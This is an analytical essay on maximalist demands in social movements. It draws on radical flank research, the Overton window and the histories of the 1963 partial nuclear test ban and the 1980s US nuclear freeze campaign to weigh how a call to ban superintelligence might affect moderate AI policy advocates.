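# Maximalist demands in nuclear disarmament and climate movements as precedents for AI ban advocacy

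## What a maximal demand is and how it could help or hurt a movement's moderates

A maximal demand is a demand for a complete halt, prohibition or abolition that goes well beyond what governments are considering at the time. Since the 1950s, campaigners have made such demands about nuclear tests, nuclear weapons, nuclear power and fossil fuels. Some people now demand a prohibition or an open-ended halt on developing superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, or on developing more capable general AI of any kind. Others share their concern but would accept licensing, testing or limits on the largest systems. It matters to both groups whether asking for a ban makes these lesser measures easier or harder to get.

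Those lesser measures, called partial measures here, are limits or reductions that grant some of a maximal demand, such as the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The movement's moderate allies are those who ask only for partial measures or who use more conventional means. They may be campaign groups, scientists or government officials.

Who counts as moderate changes over time. In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Herbert Haines defines a group as radical to the degree that outside audiences regard its objectives, rhetoric and tactics as illegitimate. Many white Americans once saw the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) as radical. By the 1960s it belonged to the civil rights mainstream, although it was still pressing old demands, such as integrated schools.

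### Demands and tactics

A demand is what a movement asks for, and tactics are the means it uses to press that demand, from petitions to road blockades. Writers on social movements use the word "radical" for both, but a group can be radical in one and not the other.

| | Conventional tactics | Disruptive tactics |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximal demand** | US nuclear freeze campaign: a halt to testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons; petitions and local votes | Extinction Rebellion: net zero emissions by 2025; blocked roads and bridges |
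| **Modest demand** | Friends of the Earth: stronger climate policies; lobbying and public campaigns | Last Generation (Germany): a motorway speed limit and cheap public transport; blocked roads |

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that the radical part of a movement usually has both a more extreme agenda and more extreme tactics, and that earlier researchers had not tried to separate their effects. When they varied the two independently in experiments, tactics accounted for most of the effect on support for moderates. A finding about people who block motorways may therefore not apply to people who circulate a petition for an AI ban.

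### Haines and the funding of civil rights groups

A movement's radical flank is the part whose demands or tactics seem more extreme than the rest. The political scientist Jo Freeman used the phrase in 1975 to describe revolutionary women's groups that made other feminists seem respectable by comparison. Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the change a radical flank causes in support for moderates. The effect is positive if the moderates gain support and negative if they lose it.

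Haines's 1984 study of the years 1957 to 1970 found that moderate civil rights organisations received more money as radical ones emerged. He was testing the common belief that militant black activists in the 1960s had provoked a white backlash that harmed the established organisations. He used donations to track outside support from year to year. If white supporters were recoiling from the whole movement, donations to its moderate organisations should have fallen as the militants became prominent.

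He extended the argument in a book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*. The political scientist Mary Nell Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, describes its method. Haines placed seven organisations on a line from moderate to radical:

- the National Urban League
- the NAACP
- the Legal Defense and Educational Fund
- the Southern Regional Council
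- the Southern Christian Leadership Conference
- the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE)
- the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC).

He then collected figures for their "exogenous income", money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations, other organisations and government. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total rose steeply during the 1960s. The income of SNCC and CORE generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise more money.

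Haines also looked at legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and two major laws on poverty and education during a racial crisis, when many black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual, legal methods. The laws addressed demands the NAACP and the Urban League had made for years. He thought officials chose the moderate option once they also faced a radical one.

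Haines's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. Morgan reports that 46 percent of the income data consists of estimates or gaps. Many of the gaps arose because the Southern Christian Leadership Conference and CORE would not open their full accounts. The moderate groups' records were more complete, so the rise in their income is better documented than the decline in the radicals' income. Morgan also objects that Haines gives the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers a large part in his argument but has no income figures for either. The Panthers formed in 1966, after all four laws had passed.

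A harder problem is that moderate income and radical activity rose together, so their timing does not show whether one caused the other. Simpson and colleagues suggest that radicals may turn to drastic tactics because a moderate group is already winning attention and support, in which case the moderates' success came first. Growing public interest in civil rights could also have increased both donations and militancy. And Haines's seven groups differed in their methods at least as much as in their aims, so his figures cannot isolate the effect of a radical demand.

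More funding is also an uncertain sign that a moderate group has benefited, because the group can lose some control over what it asks for. *The Price of Civil Rights* links an earlier, substantial change in the NAACP's agenda to the organization's biggest funder, the American Fund for Public Service.

### Contrast and guilt by association

There are two rival accounts of how a radical flank affects public opinion. In the first, called contrast, people compare the moderates with the radicals and find the moderates reasonable. According to Simpson and colleagues, the moderate group looks less extreme beside the radical one, so people who think of themselves as sensible identify with the moderates more readily, and that identification leads them to support the group.

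Guilt by association has the opposite effect. People judge everyone in a movement by its most extreme members, so the moderates look more extreme than they would have alone, fewer people identify with them, and support falls. A legislator who hears a call to ban superintelligence might find a licensing bill mild by comparison, or might dismiss it as the work of the same alarmists.

Both reactions are psychologically plausible, and which one occurs probably depends on the circumstances. Simpson and colleagues expect contrast to be more likely when people meet the two groups close together in time, and the radical group's image to spread to the moderates when more time passes in between. Moderates can also affect the outcome by publicly separating themselves from the radicals, and opponents can affect it by trying to link the two groups.

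The political scientist Devashree Gupta modelled part of this as a game in which the moderates first choose whether to distance themselves from the radicals, and the government then chooses whether to make concessions. If the moderates have kept their distance and the government concedes, only the moderates benefit. A strong government that refuses suppresses the whole movement, while a weak one that refuses leaves the moderates discredited and the radicals in the lead. In this model, keeping their distance helps the moderates only when someone in power is willing to deal with them.

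### The Overton window

Advocates often make the contrast argument in terms of the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without serious political damage. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, while looking for a way to persuade people to support the organisation. According to the Mackinac Center's *Larry Reed and Joe Lehman on the Overton Window and Joe Overton*, he made a cardboard mock-up of a brochure with a sliding window on it.

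Overton's colleague Joseph Lehman (2009) explains that Overton arranged the possible policies on an issue in order, from less freedom to more. In education the list would run from compulsory federal schools at one end to no government involvement at the other. At any moment a group of neighbouring policies is politically acceptable, and a politician who supports a policy outside it risks defeat. This group is the window, and it can move, widen or narrow. National prohibition of alcohol was inside the window a century ago and is far outside it today.

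In the original idea, as Lehman explains it, politicians seldom move the window. Social change comes first, then political change, and finally policy. The Mackinac Center concludes that someone with an unpopular idea should build support for it across society, and that politicians will then accept it. On this view, advocates argue for a policy because they want it, and they succeed by convincing people.

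Later users turned this description of politicians' constraints into advice to ask for extremes. Overton died in 2003 without writing the idea down, as The New Republic recounts, and Lehman named it and taught it to other conservative think tanks. In 2006 the conservative blogger Joshua Treviño published an account of it, and a contributor to the liberal site Daily Kos urged Democrats to learn from him, writing, "You win policy debates by crafting arguments for extreme positions". Treviño replied, more cautiously, that it was a method for creating political possibilities, not for winning elections or passing laws. A 2010 thriller by the broadcaster Glenn Beck then presented the window as a plot to place false extremes at both ends of a debate so that the middle would look moderate.

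The journalist Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, calls the later version of the Overton window a "mutant strain". His clearest example comes from *Beautiful Trouble*, a guide for activists, which advised people who wanted a public health insurance option in the United States to promote the campaign for a fully public system, so that the option would look conservative. This tactic doesn't require the larger proposal to be good, because nobody has to be convinced by it. Lehman has also objected to such uses, and the Mackinac Center complains that people often misapply the term.

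The distinction between the two versions is not perfectly clear. The New Republic attributes to Overton the view that a cogent case for an "unthinkable" policy achieves more than a request for small changes, and no text by Overton exists to settle the matter. The distinction is still useful because it separates an advocate who wants a ban on superintelligence and argues for it, as Overton described, from one who wants licensing and calls for a ban only to make licensing look moderate by contrast.

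There is little evidence that either version explains how policy changes. Treviño attributed Michigan's shift towards school choice to a deliberate effort to move the window. A speaker on WNYC Studios' *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy* found it "kind of absurd" to think that Overton had achieved this alone, given the state's politics and the other advocates of school choice there.

### Other ways a demand can act

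A maximal demand can also change an issue's salience, which is how much attention it gets, separate from which side people take. A call to stop something is easy to report and repeat, and it may draw in volunteers who would not work for a schedule of limits. It can also divide a movement. Kretschmer, in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*, notes that scholars have described factionalism as a fatal blunder, but more recent research finds that internal conflict has varied and sometimes surprising results.

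A demand for prohibition may also stigmatise an industry. If enough people see a company's main business as illegitimate, it may struggle to attract investors, staff or political allies even if no law changes.

In a legislature, a large demand can serve as an opening bid, which Yglesias distinguishes from any framing effect. The sponsor of a housing bill often starts high and accepts something smaller, but this works because other legislators already accept the basic case. If they think the idea is foolish, they do not negotiate, and the demand can damage the movement's credibility. Yglesias argues that the slogan "abolish the police" did such damage in the United States by making ordinary police reform a subject that Democratic leaders wished to avoid. However, he does not compare this with what would have happened without the slogan, and a Senate split evenly between the parties was an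 obstacle to reform in any case.

Opponents may also respond by repressing the movement, although repression is more often a reaction to tactics than to demands. Or they may co-opt it by adopting its language or a weaker version of its demand so that the pressure drops. Co-optation can be hard to distinguish from partial success, because the same treaty or law may be a step towards the full demand or the reason the campaign for it collapsed. The difference usually becomes clear in the years after the concession.

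### Four questions for each case

To compare campaigns that differ as much as these do, it helps to ask the same four questions of each:

1. What did the campaigners demand, and how far was it from what governments were then considering?
2. What did they obtain, including partial measures and changes that fell short of law?
3. What happened to their moderate allies, in support, money and access to officials?
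4. What would have happened anyway?

The fourth question is how much the campaign changed the outcome compared with what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual effect. This is the hardest question to answer because nobody can observe what would have happened. Large campaigns tend to form when an accident, a war scare or new scientific findings have already alarmed the public, and the same events push governments to act. Campaigners have reason to claim credit for the result, while officials have reason to deny that the campaign influenced them. Researchers also tend to study famous movements.

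A protest's effect can be unclear even when the protest is short and public opinion is measured well. In November 2022 Social Change Lab, a research group, surveyed the same British adults before and after a week in which Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London. Support for climate policies rose, but the United Nations climate conference COP27 was held at the same time, and Social Change Lab attributed most of the rise to news coverage of the conference.

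For campaigns that lasted years, the best available evidence is indirect. Government papers may show that officials were already discussing a measure before the campaign began. A similar country with no such campaign may or may not have adopted the same policy at about the same time. A minister may have changed position within days of a protest, or only after an election or a reactor accident. Such evidence can make one explanation more likely than another, but it rarely rules any out.

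## The campaign for a nuclear test ban and the partial treaty of 1963

The campaign against nuclear testing is the earliest of the cases. The US government has declassified many of its papers on the negotiations. These papers show what officials were considering before the campaign grew, and why a demand to end all nuclear explosions led to a treaty that still allowed them underground.

### Fallout and the campaign against testing

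At the end of February 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Burr and Montford's collection of declassified papers, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), gives its yield as 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb and almost twice what the testers had expected. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them died. A military study that May found that a bomb this size could make about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life.

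Fallout made nuclear testing a public health issue. Strontium-90, a component of fallout, behaves like calcium, so it passed from grass into milk and then into children's bones and teeth. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US weapons programme, denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised concerns about strontium-90 in food. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 study by US health agencies that tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

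The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) formed in 1957 and called on all countries to stop testing at once. It pursued this maximal demand through conventional tactics such as newspaper advertisements, petitions and rallies. The chemist Linus Pauling collected signatures from more than 9,000 scientists on a petition to end testing, which he sent to the United Nations in 1958. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women left their homes and jobs for a day in the first action of Women Strike for Peace, whose members often spoke as mothers worried about fallout in milk. A few pacifists went further, and in 1958 four of them tried to sail a small boat, the Golden Rule, into the Pacific test zone.

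Because the Soviet Union had proposed a test ban in 1955, it was easy to portray American supporters of a ban as Soviet sympathisers. When a senator alleged in 1960 that communists had infiltrated SANE, its leaders barred communists from membership, and several prominent members resigned in protest. The accusation concerned members' suspected loyalties more than the scale of SANE's demands.

### The moratorium of 1958–1961

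US officials discussed a halt to testing three years before SANE existed. In May 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower told his National Security Council that a moratorium would put the Soviets in a difficult position, and complained, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." The Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon opposed him because they believed testing kept the United States ahead. In 1957 he endorsed a ban, but only with international inspections and a halt to producing material for weapons. Kimball and Boese say in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that these conditions guaranteed a Soviet refusal.

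In 1958, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised Eisenhower that the United States would be ahead in nearly all classes of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve its lead. On 31 March, the Soviet government announced that it was stopping its tests. Over the summer, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and agreed that a network of monitoring posts could detect most violations. Eisenhower then offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October if the other nuclear powers did the same, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all hurried through a last round of tests before that date.

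For nearly three years none of them carried out a full-scale test. Campaigners had what they demanded, but only for as long as each government chose to continue. SANE was less than a year old when Eisenhower made his offer, so it can't have been the main cause. Opinion abroad probably mattered more. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned colleagues in April 1958 that continued testing could cost the United States its allies and leave it morally isolated.

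The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, when the Soviet Union resumed testing under pressure from its military. President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests that month and atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962 the four nuclear powers, which by then included France, carried out a record 178 tests.

### Why the comprehensive ban failed

Underground explosions and earthquakes both appear on a seismograph as tremors. The scientists at Geneva estimated that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Somebody would have to visit the sites of tremors that remained doubtful and look for evidence. The scientists did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a visit was necessary.

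Soon afterwards the US position hardened because of a mistake. Data from American underground tests in late 1958 seemed to show that earthquakes were much harder to identify than the Geneva scientists had thought, and that far more of them resembled small explosions. US negotiators presented these findings in January 1959, and the Soviets dismissed them as a diversion. Dulles admitted in private that the findings would look like a breach of faith. The Air Force office that analysed the data had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

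Edward Teller, the physicist who directed one of the two US weapons laboratories, also argued that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This technique, known as decoupling, weakens the tremor because less of the explosion's energy reaches the surrounding rock.

The Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies and at first wanted a veto over each visit. In May 1959 Premier Nikita Khrushchev suggested agreeing in advance on a fixed number of visits, so that individual visits would not need a vote. The dispute was then about how many visits to allow.

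| Period | United States: inspections a year on Soviet territory | Soviet Union: inspections it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | Officials discussed 100 | "No large number" |
| Early 1960s | 20, about a fifth of unidentified tremors | Usually 3 |
| Late 1961 | Still wanted inspections | None |
| End of 1962 to spring 1963 | 8 to 10; Kennedy would consider 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Still wanted inspections for any underground ban | None |

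The records give little support for the idea that slightly more public pressure would have produced a complete ban in early 1963, although the two sides were only a few inspection visits apart. Kennedy's flexibility depended on the negotiators agreeing how inspectors would work, and they never did. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", a concern that applied to three visits as much as to six. Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate, where conservative Republicans had long insisted on a verification system with no gaps. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought some risk of cheating was better than a world with no treaty, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, disagreed.

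### A ban that needed no inspectors

Tests above ground were easier to detect from a distance than underground tests. Unlike an earthquake, an explosion in the air releases radioactive debris, which aircraft and ground stations can collect thousands of miles away. Sound from an underwater explosion also travels a long way through the sea. Detection in space was less certain, and McNamara later recalled a military argument that the Soviets might test behind the moon, but inspectors on Soviet soil could not have detected such a test either. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the negotiators removed the need for on-site inspections by leaving out underground tests. This made it easier to ban the tests that frightened the public most.

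The idea of a limited ban came largely from officials who wanted testing to continue. Teller raised the possibility of exempting some underground tests in September 1958. In January 1959 John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning atmospheric tests while allowing underground ones. Dulles thought this was politically impossible because the world would blame the United States for abandoning the full ban. Eisenhower nevertheless offered an atmospheric ban that April, and Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan offered one in September 1961. The Soviet government rejected both offers and insisted on a comprehensive ban.

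The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager to reduce tension. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of SANE, carried messages between them, and in June 1963 Kennedy called publicly for a treaty. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a limited ban. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July and ended ten days later, and ministers from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 5 August.

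Both governments had reasons for signing that had little to do with fallout. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he worried especially about China. His chief negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese government, which was quarrelling with his own. The Soviets also wanted to prevent West Germany from getting nuclear weapons.

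### The price of Senate approval

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs were still arguing that the United States needed to test in every environment to achieve or maintain superiority. Their open opposition would have sunk the treaty in the Senate. They agreed to support it on four conditions, the "safeguards", which the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reproduces in full:

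- "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep scientists
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better monitoring of the treaty and of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

Kennedy gave Senate leaders written assurances on these points on 10 September, which won over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen. Two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19. Kennedy had also campaigned for public support, and Burr and Montford attribute the treaty's popularity partly to years of work by anti-nuclear activists. Cousins and other supporters of a complete ban thus helped win approval for the treaty, although Kennedy's assurances committed the United States to more underground testing.

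### Whether the partial treaty was worth having

By the usual published counts, the United States carried out about 300 nuclear tests through 1962 and about 730 from 1963 until it stopped in 1992. The Soviet Union carried out about 220 through 1962 and about 490 after that. Almost all of the later tests were underground. The yearly total never again reached the 1962 record, but that year was exceptional because both countries were catching up after the moratorium.

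The case for the treaty rests mainly on health. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, which ended most fallout, although France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), credits the protest movement with pushing reluctant governments towards this result. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later said that Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling did more to move Kennedy towards the treaty than arms control specialists in the government did. Officials seldom have a motive to credit protesters over their own colleagues, so his testimony deserves some weight, but it's still one man's recollection.

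Critics reply that the treaty removed the movement's most persuasive grievance. Kimball and Boese, who favour a comprehensive ban, argue that the treaty reduced public pressure for further agreements by ending the most visible part of the arms race. Weapons development continued through underground tests. In 1971 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that tests since 1963 had made possible the Poseidon and Minuteman III missile systems in their existing form. On this view the treaty was close to co-optation, because officials who wanted to keep testing gave up only the part that the public could see.

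The two accounts are compatible because they concern different periods. In 1963 campaigners probably could not have won a complete ban by holding out, since Khrushchev would not accept a single inspection. Rejecting the partial treaty would have meant more fallout, with no obvious gain. The loss came later, when methods of detecting underground tests were improving but the public was putting less pressure on governments to use them. The treaty was not the only reason that pressure fell. By 1965 SANE and Women Strike for Peace were putting much of their effort into opposing the Vietnam War, which would have drawn people away from the test ban in any case.

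The campaign's focus on fallout contributed to its loss of members. People who had joined because of strontium-90 in milk had little reason to object to underground tests in Nevada. A campaign about the arms race itself might have kept its members longer, but it would probably have attracted fewer.

The effect of the demand for a complete ban is harder to determine than that of the alarm about fallout. The demand made an atmospheric ban attractive to McCone and others who would have preferred no limits, which fits the contrast argument. It may also have delayed the atmospheric ban. The United States offered one in 1959, but the Soviet government, which had made the complete ban its cause, refused it for four years. In 1961 and 1962 the two countries carried out more than 200 tests. But talks on a complete ban had helped sustain the moratorium before those tests, so the net effect on fallout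 is uncertain.

### The comprehensive ban after 1963

The demand for a complete ban survived largely because countries without nuclear weapons kept pressing for it. The preamble to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which these countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, refers to ending all tests. The treaty's members extended it indefinitely in 1995 on the basis of a promise to finish a comprehensive ban by 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups. In the meantime, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed only to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

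The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, and in 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium that US presidents have continued. David Cortright of the Kroc Institute, a former director of SANE, credits a campaign begun by the group American Peace Test. The end of the Cold War had also removed much of the reason for testing, and Cortright does not separate the two causes.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, after a debate that resembled the one in 1963, about cheating and the reliability of untested weapons. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The news agency AP reported in August 2026 that 179 countries had ratified the treaty, but that nine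 of the 44, including the United States, China and Russia, had either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification.

The ban has worked much better than its legal status suggests. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, the last by North Korea in 2017.

### Testing restraint in late 2026

In October 2025 President Donald Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that some people took the order to refer to missiles. In 2026 the US government accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, which China denies. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw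 cited suspected Chinese tests that August to justify preparing to resume explosive testing, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

Explosive testing had not resumed by early October 2026. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and campaigns against testing, said in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive tests that year, but he believed it was still exploring its options. Russia says it will keep its moratorium unless the United States or another signatory tests, and that it would respond if one did, according to the state news agency Sputnik's *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026).

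On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which maintains US warheads, set off a large chemical explosion under Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. Trevithick reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) that the experiment imitated a decoupled explosion. Teller had raised this method of evasion in 1958. Monitoring has improved greatly since then, but the Arms Control Association says the seismic data from Lop Nur are inconclusive. The 1996 treaty would allow inspectors to visit the site at short notice, but it has not entered into force.

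## The nuclear freeze campaign in the United States, 1980–1987

For about fifteen years after the 1963 treaty, few Americans campaigned against nuclear weapons. This changed at the end of the 1970s. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range missiles and bombers, stalled in the US Senate, and in 1981 President Ronald Reagan began a large military build-up. The nuclear freeze campaign grew as alarm spread. Like SANE in 1957, it demanded a complete halt, but its founder tried harder to make the demand acceptable to people who distrusted the Soviet Union.

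### A halt that would bind both countries

Randall Forsberg was a defence researcher who gave talks to peace groups. In December 1979 she addressed the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, a large anti-nuclear organisation. Its main backers were already promoting a unilateral US moratorium on producing and deploying nuclear weapons. As Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told the meeting that if they made the moratorium bilateral, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

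Forsberg set out the idea in the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which her institute and three peace organisations published in April 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to halt at once the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and of missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Each country would keep what it had. She argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither side would lose by stopping, and that deep reductions could follow.

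The freeze proposal was bilateral mainly to win over ordinary voters. *The SDI* (Santese 2023) quotes Forsberg's view that peace groups could supply thousands of committed activists, but no major disarmament effort could succeed without the support of most middle-class, middle-of-the-road citizens. Many of those citizens would have rejected a halt that left the Soviet Union free to continue. But no American election or act of Congress could bring about a bilateral freeze on its own, because the Soviet government also had to agree.

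Forsberg also claimed that each country could verify a freeze with its existing monitoring equipment, and more easily than it could verify the complicated limits in the SALT treaties. This is plausible for deployment, since any new missile silo would violate a complete halt. It's less convincing for production, which takes place inside factories, and for underground tests, whose verification the two governments had disputed since 1958.

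Santese calls the freeze a moderate proposal. It was moderate compared with the peace movement's other proposals, but it was still a maximal demand compared with government policy. SALT II would have set ceilings and let both countries build new weapons beneath them, and Reagan wanted more weapons than his predecessor had planned. The historian Henry Maar describes the freeze in his book *Freeze!* (2022) as "at once both conservative and radical" (quoted in Cortright, *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, 2022).

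### Town meetings, churches and ballots

Forsberg and a fellow activist drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over peace groups, then large membership organisations, then the wider public, and only after that enter electoral politics. According to Cortright's *Peace Movements and Policy* (2024), the founding strategy document argued that entering national politics too early would do more harm than good.

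In November 1980, ahead of the plan, local activists led by Randall Kehler, a pacifist jailed for resisting the Vietnam draft, put a freeze question on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. Wittner says the freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, counts only the 33 places where Reagan won the presidential vote on the same day, and says the freeze carried 30 of them. Cortright reports that it won 59 percent of the vote. The figures are compatible, and the first two together suggest that the three towns that rejected the freeze had all voted for Reagan.

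The campaign's organisers chose respectable methods. They turned down office space offered by East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St Louis. Supporters took freeze resolutions to the churches, unions, professional associations and town meetings they already belonged to. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted in favour. Most large religious bodies and 25 national trade unions endorsed the freeze. The Catholic bishops did not formally endorse the campaign, but in 1983 they used almost Forsberg's wording when they called for immediate bilateral agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons.

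Wittner counts 23 state legislatures in which one or both houses had endorsed the freeze by November 1983, but Cortright gives 17. Cortright's lower number may leave out states where only one house voted for the freeze, or it may come from an earlier date.

On 12 June 1982 the movement held what was then the largest political rally in US history, in New York's Central Park. Wittner, Maar and Cortright put the crowd at or near a million, while a press agency's photo caption of the march gives about 750,000. That autumn, people in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties voted on freeze ballot questions. The freeze won everywhere except Arizona and three local contests. Santese reports the campaign's own count of 11.6 million votes in favor and 7.9 million against. In California, Reagan's home state, the freeze won by only 52 to 48 percent, after supporters had spent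 about $2 million on advertising.

Five polls in 1983 found average support for the freeze of 72 percent, with 20 percent opposed, almost the same as in 1982. But a Gallup poll in June 1981 had already found 72 percent in favour of a US-Soviet agreement to build no more nuclear weapons. Few people outside peace circles knew of the campaign then, and a Newsweek poll in March 1982 found that 43 percent of Americans still had not heard of it. The campaign therefore seems to have changed few minds about the freeze itself. It made the issue more salient by giving people who already agreed with the idea something to sign and vote for.

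Events also helped the freeze campaign. Reagan said in October 1981 that a nuclear exchange could stay limited to Europe, and his officials talked about winning a nuclear war. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, also cites the recession of 1981–1982 as a factor. Reagan planned to raise military spending from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion in 1986 while cutting social programmes, and unemployment reached 10.8 percent. Some people probably voted for the freeze to protest that budget.

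### How Congress changed the demand

Representative Edward Markey introduced a freeze resolution in February 1982, and Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced theirs on 10 March, about two years before the campaign had planned to enter national politics. Newspapers that had treated the movement as minor began to cover it prominently. The campaign also lost control of the wording. Forsberg's Call demanded an immediate freeze, while the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution called for the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve one. The resolution was also non-binding, so it would not have stopped any weapons even if both houses had passed it.

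| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1982 | House Foreign Affairs Committee approves a freeze resolution | 26 to 9 |
| 5 August 1982 | House rejects it | 204 to 202 |
| 4 May 1983 | House passes an amended resolution | 278 to 149 |
| 20 July 1983 | House refuses to remove money for the MX missile | 220 to 207 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate sets aside a freeze amendment by Kennedy | 58 to 40 |

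The House had more Democrats when it voted in 1983 than in 1982, but the resolution's text had also changed. Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* describes more than 40 hours of debate over seven weeks, after which both sides claimed to have won. The House rejected amendments that would have exempted Reagan's build-up or made the freeze optional, but accepted others that weakened the resolution considerably. The summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) shows that the final text kept the phrase "when and how" and excluded submarines. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that, under an amendment by Representative Elliott Levitas, any freeze would end if reductions did not follow within a set time. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1983), the president called an immediate freeze "fundamentally flawed" and welcomed the Levitas amendment.

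Members of Congress who disliked the freeze but wanted something to offer frightened voters proposed alternatives. In 1982 Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner called for a freeze only after both countries had cut their forces to equal and much lower levels. Reagan endorsed this version, which let his build-up continue in the meantime. Early in 1983, Senators William Cohen and Sam Nunn began to promote the "build-down", which would require a country to destroy more than one old warhead for each new one it deployed, so the total would fall while both arsenals became more modern. Reagan added a form of it to the US negotiating position in October 1983, but the Soviet government rejected it.

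The build-down can be seen as a partial measure that the freeze made politically attractive, or as co-optation. It shared the campaign's eventual aim of fewer weapons, but it permitted the new missiles that Forsberg most wanted to prevent. She and other critics of the build-up worried especially about new weapons accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, because such weapons give both governments a reason to fire first in a crisis.

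### The MX missile and the moderates

The MX was a missile of this kind, with ten warheads that could each strike a different target. In December 1982 Congress withheld money for the first five until the administration found a satisfactory way to base them. Cockburn and Ridgeway wrote in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (1983) that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation.

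The administration eventually got 50 MX missiles, down from the 200 that President Jimmy Carter had planned. Cortright credits a separate but allied lobbying campaign with the reduction, but Reagan himself halved the number in October 1981, when he also dropped Carter's scheme to move the missiles among thousands of shelters in Utah and Nevada. Many residents of those states had opposed the scheme for local reasons. The anti-nuclear movement more plausibly contributed to the later cut from 100 to 50, although doubts about whether the missile could survive a Soviet attack also lost it votes.

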